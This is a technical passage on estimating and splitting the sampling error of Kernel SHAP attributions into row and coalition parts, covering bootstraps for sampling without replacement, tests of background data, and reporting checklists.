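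The rule doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. With a gap of 0.40, it allows a standard error of 0.004, which is too large to separate attributions of 0.050 and 0.048. Checking the order of two features requires the standard error of their difference, which you can compute from the same batches. The rule may also never stop the sampling. If every true attribution is zero, the gap is only noise and shrinks as fast as the standard error, so their ratio never falls.

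Covert and Lee assumed the $1/n$ rate for ordinary Kernel SHAP because it held in their experiments. Mayer and Wüthrich proved it in *Shapley Values* and gave a formula for the standard error that doesn't require batches. The formula combines the sampled coalition patterns with the surrogate's squared error on each one. In a four-feature example, it matched the actual spread of the estimates over 1,000 repetitions with as few as 256 draws. This was an easy test because four features have only 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones.

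### Bootstraps for coalitions drawn without replacement

These formulas assume that the same coalition can be drawn more than once. If the software draws without replacement, the error is zero once the sample includes every coalition, and an estimate of the error should be zero too.

The ordinary bootstrap fails this test. It draws a new sample, with replacement, from the coalitions already tested and refits the attributions. It repeats this several hundred times and uses the spread of the results to estimate the error. Even if the original sample contains every coalition, the resamples omit some and repeat others, so the estimate stays above zero.

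*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) proposes a symmetric bootstrap that corrects this. It treats each coalition size separately. If the sample contains $n$ of the $N$ coalitions of a given size, each resample includes a share $n/N$ of the sampled coalitions once, includes half of the rest twice, and omits the other half. For example, if 20 of 40 coalitions were sampled, ten of the 20 appear once, five appear twice and five are left out.

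The number of times a coalition appears then has a mean of 1 and a variance of $1-n/N$, as sampling theory requires. In the ordinary bootstrap, the variance is close to 1. Sampling half of the coalitions therefore multiplies the estimated standard error by $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, and sampling all of them reduces it to zero. The older doubled half bootstrap of Antal and Tillé works similarly, but the number of coalitions it keeps once is random.

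Aanes compared both with the ordinary bootstrap in shapr, an R package for conditional Shapley values. He explained a linear model of life expectancy, ran each sampling method 300 times to find the actual spread, and checked the bootstrap estimates against it.

| Method | 5 features, 16 coalitions | 16 features, 402 coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric bootstrap | Slightly too small for some features | Close |
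| Doubled half bootstrap | Poor | Close |
| Bootstrap in shapr | Sometimes too large | Too small for most features |

In the small study, about 16 of every 300 symmetric resamples and 50 of every 300 doubled half resamples contained too few different coalitions to determine the attributions. Aanes discarded them, which may have removed some of the most extreme results and made the estimates too small.

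The large study is closer to practice, since anyone with five features can use all 32 coalitions instead of sampling them. In that study, shapr's estimated error was too small, although ignoring the correction should make it too large. Something else must explain this, perhaps the way the package draws coalitions in successive batches. A linear model is also a narrow test, so it would be sensible to check any of these bootstraps against a few full repetitions before relying on it.

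### Why a narrow interval can be wrong

All these methods treat the value function as fixed, so their intervals leave out the error from the choice of rows. For the unbalanced sample of ten rows in the product example, the symmetric bootstrap would correctly give a coalition error of zero. A reader who mistook this for the total error would think the wrong attribution of 1.95 was exact.

Intervals for a feature's overall importance don't show how precise an individual explanation is either. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) develops intervals for quantities that summarise attributions over a whole population, and these averages can be precise even when the individual explanations are not.

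Estimating the row error often takes little extra computation because, for any fixed set of sampled coalitions, Kernel SHAP's explanation is still the average of the explanations from each row alone. If the software keeps the outputs for each row instead of only their average, it can compute all the single-row attributions without running the model again. With 100 random rows and single-row attributions whose standard deviation is 0.2, the standard error from the rows is $0.2/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.02.

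### Splitting the variance between rows and coalitions

Someone who wants a more accurate explanation has to decide whether to add rows or coalitions, which depends on how much each contributes to the error. Suppose a run uses $m$ random rows and $c$ random coalitions, drawn independently. Write its attribution as

$$\hat\phi=\phi+r+s+e,$$

where $\phi$ is the target attribution. The row error $r$ is what remains after averaging over all possible coalition samples, and the coalition error $s$ is what remains after averaging over all possible backgrounds. The last term, $e$, is specific to the combination. Kernel SHAP's bias was negligible in Covert and Lee's experiments, so each term has a mean of about zero. The three terms are uncorrelated because the two samples are independent, so their variances add up.

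The row error is an average over $m$ independent rows, so its variance is $A/m$ for some constant $A$. The coalition error has a variance of about $C/c$, by the $1/n$ rate. The combined term shrinks when either sample grows, which gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi)\approx\frac{A}{m}+\frac{C}{c}+\frac{D}{mc}.$$

With 100 rows or more, the last term will often be minor because it is divided by both sample sizes.

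To estimate the parts, one can draw several backgrounds and several coalition samples and compute the explanation for every combination. This invented example gives the attribution of one feature:

| | Coalition sample 1 | Coalition sample 2 | Coalition sample 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background A | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Background B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Background C | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
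| Average | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The averages for the three backgrounds, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, have a variance of 0.0004, which is the background part. The averages for the three coalition samples, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11, have a variance of 0.0001, which is the coalition part. Here the two effects add up exactly in every cell, so the combined term is zero. With real results, they don't, and the leftover variance inflates both parts. For $K$ backgrounds and $L$ coalition samples, this variance is the sum of the squared deviations from the additive pattern, divided by $(K-1)(L-1)$. The correction subtracts $1/L$ of it from the background part and $1/K$ of it from the coalition part.

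A single run in this example has a variance of 0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.0224. The table shows the effect of changing the samples.

| Change | Background part | Coalition part | Standard deviation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.0224 | 1 |
| Twice the coalitions | 0.0004 | 0.00005 | 0.0212 | 2 |
| Twice the rows | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0173 | 2 |
| Twice the rows, half the coalitions | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0200 | 1 |

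The number of model evaluations is the product of the numbers of coalitions, rows and cases, so doubling the rows takes as much computation as doubling the coalitions. Doubling the rows reduces the standard deviation by 23 per cent, while doubling the coalitions reduces it by only 5 per cent. Adding coalitions alone cannot bring it below 0.02. The last line improves accuracy without extra computation. For a fixed product of rows and coalitions, the variance is lowest when the rows and the coalitions contribute equally to it.

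Which source contributes more error depends on the model, the feature and the case. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) split the variance in a similar way for games whose values are themselves random. The variance fell roughly in proportion to the number of sampled games, and sampling the games contributed more variance than using a limited number of the orders in which players joined. In an explanation with many features and strong interactions, the sampled coalitions could easily contribute more than the background data.

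A three-by-three grid takes nine runs per case, so it makes sense to use it on a small set of cases. The credit calculation by Hwang and colleagues took 24 hours for 9,000 cases, or about 920 million hybrid inputs. At that speed, a grid for 100 cases with samples of the same size would take 2.4 hours. Averaging the nine runs also gives a better explanation, since the average in the example has a standard deviation of 0.013.

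Three backgrounds give only a rough estimate, though. If the errors are normally distributed, the true standard deviation between backgrounds could plausibly be from half to six times the estimate. With ten backgrounds, the range is about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

The grid works only if each column uses the same coalitions. In Hwang and colleagues' setup, the coalition seed had no effect when Kernel SHAP sampled coalitions. Saving the list of coalitions and reusing it, as in the motion benchmark, is safer than relying on a seed.

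The grid also can't detect an error that every cell shares. If all the backgrounds come from the wrong reference group, or the method always leaves out middle-sized coalitions, the nine results can agree closely and all be wrong. Comparing ranks between repeated runs can't detect shared errors either.

### Testing a background against its source

A reviewer who receives a finished explanation may have only one background to examine. Statistical tests can check whether that background looks like a random sample from the data it supposedly came from.

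The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for a single numerical feature. It compares the share of rows at or below each value in the background and in the source, and takes the largest gap. With a large source, the test rejects the background at the 5 per cent level if that gap exceeds about 14 percentage points for 100 background rows, or about 4 points for 1,000.

Small backgrounds easily pass a significance test against the full data, although they are the most likely to have large errors. Suppose 20 per cent of past applicants have high debt, but 27 per cent of the 100 background rows do. Across random samples of 100, this share has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so the difference isn't significant. But if the model simply adds 1 to the risk score for high debt, the debt attribution for an applicant without high debt changes from −0.20 to −0.27, or by about a third.

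Testing each feature separately also doesn't check how the features combine, and it produces false alarms. With 20 independent features, a random background has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one test at the 5 per cent level. Comparing the model's outputs is useful but checks only the base value, which was the same for every background in the product example.

A better approach is to choose one overall measure and compare the background with random samples of the same size:

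1. Measure the background's distance from the source, for example by maximum mean discrepancy or by the error in $v(S)$ for a few dozen coalitions.
2. Draw 999 random samples of the same size from the source and measure the same distance for each.
3. Treat the background as unusual if its distance is among the largest 5 per cent.

Measuring the error in $v(S)$ takes more model runs, but it tests the quantity used to compute the explanation. The background data must also come from the intended reference group. A background of accepted applicants should fail a comparison with all applicants, because it represents a different population.

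Passing such tests does not rule out deliberate selection, as Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, in *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023), showed.

The reviewer should therefore draw the background rows. The developer would first fix the model and hand over the complete source data, and the reviewer would then choose the seed and the number of rows. This removes the developer's control over the sample but not over the source, so the reviewer still needs to know how the developer collected the data and which records are missing. Drawing several backgrounds also lets the reviewer estimate the row error.

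### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions, and they note that it is not an established standard. Under the checklist, authors should state the reference distribution for the background, the number of rows drawn from it, the value function, how they chose coalitions and how many they tested. If the method involves sampling, they should also report the seeds and, where feasible, variance estimates and convergence checks.

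The other items cover the model and output being explained, the grouping of features, the mathematical properties of the method, and the known failures that might apply. Authors should also report at least one measure of faithfulness, one of stability, and a sanity check, such as testing whether the attributions change when the model's weights are randomised.

Sarpong and Commey suggest a similar sequence for investigating two explanations that disagree. The first step is to check that both explain the same output with the same features, and the second is to check that they use the same value function and background. The third is to compare each with a reference from a larger sample. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks counts as a substantive difference between the methods.

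One of their sample reports shows how easy it is to overlook row error. It describes a credit model explained with an exact algorithm for trees and 1,000 reference samples from the training data. Under approximation, it states "exact computation; no sampling error". Unless those 1,000 rows are the entire training set, the attributions still contain row error.

Two separate entries would prevent this. For that credit model, one would list the coalition error as zero, and the other would list the largest standard error from the 1,000 rows.
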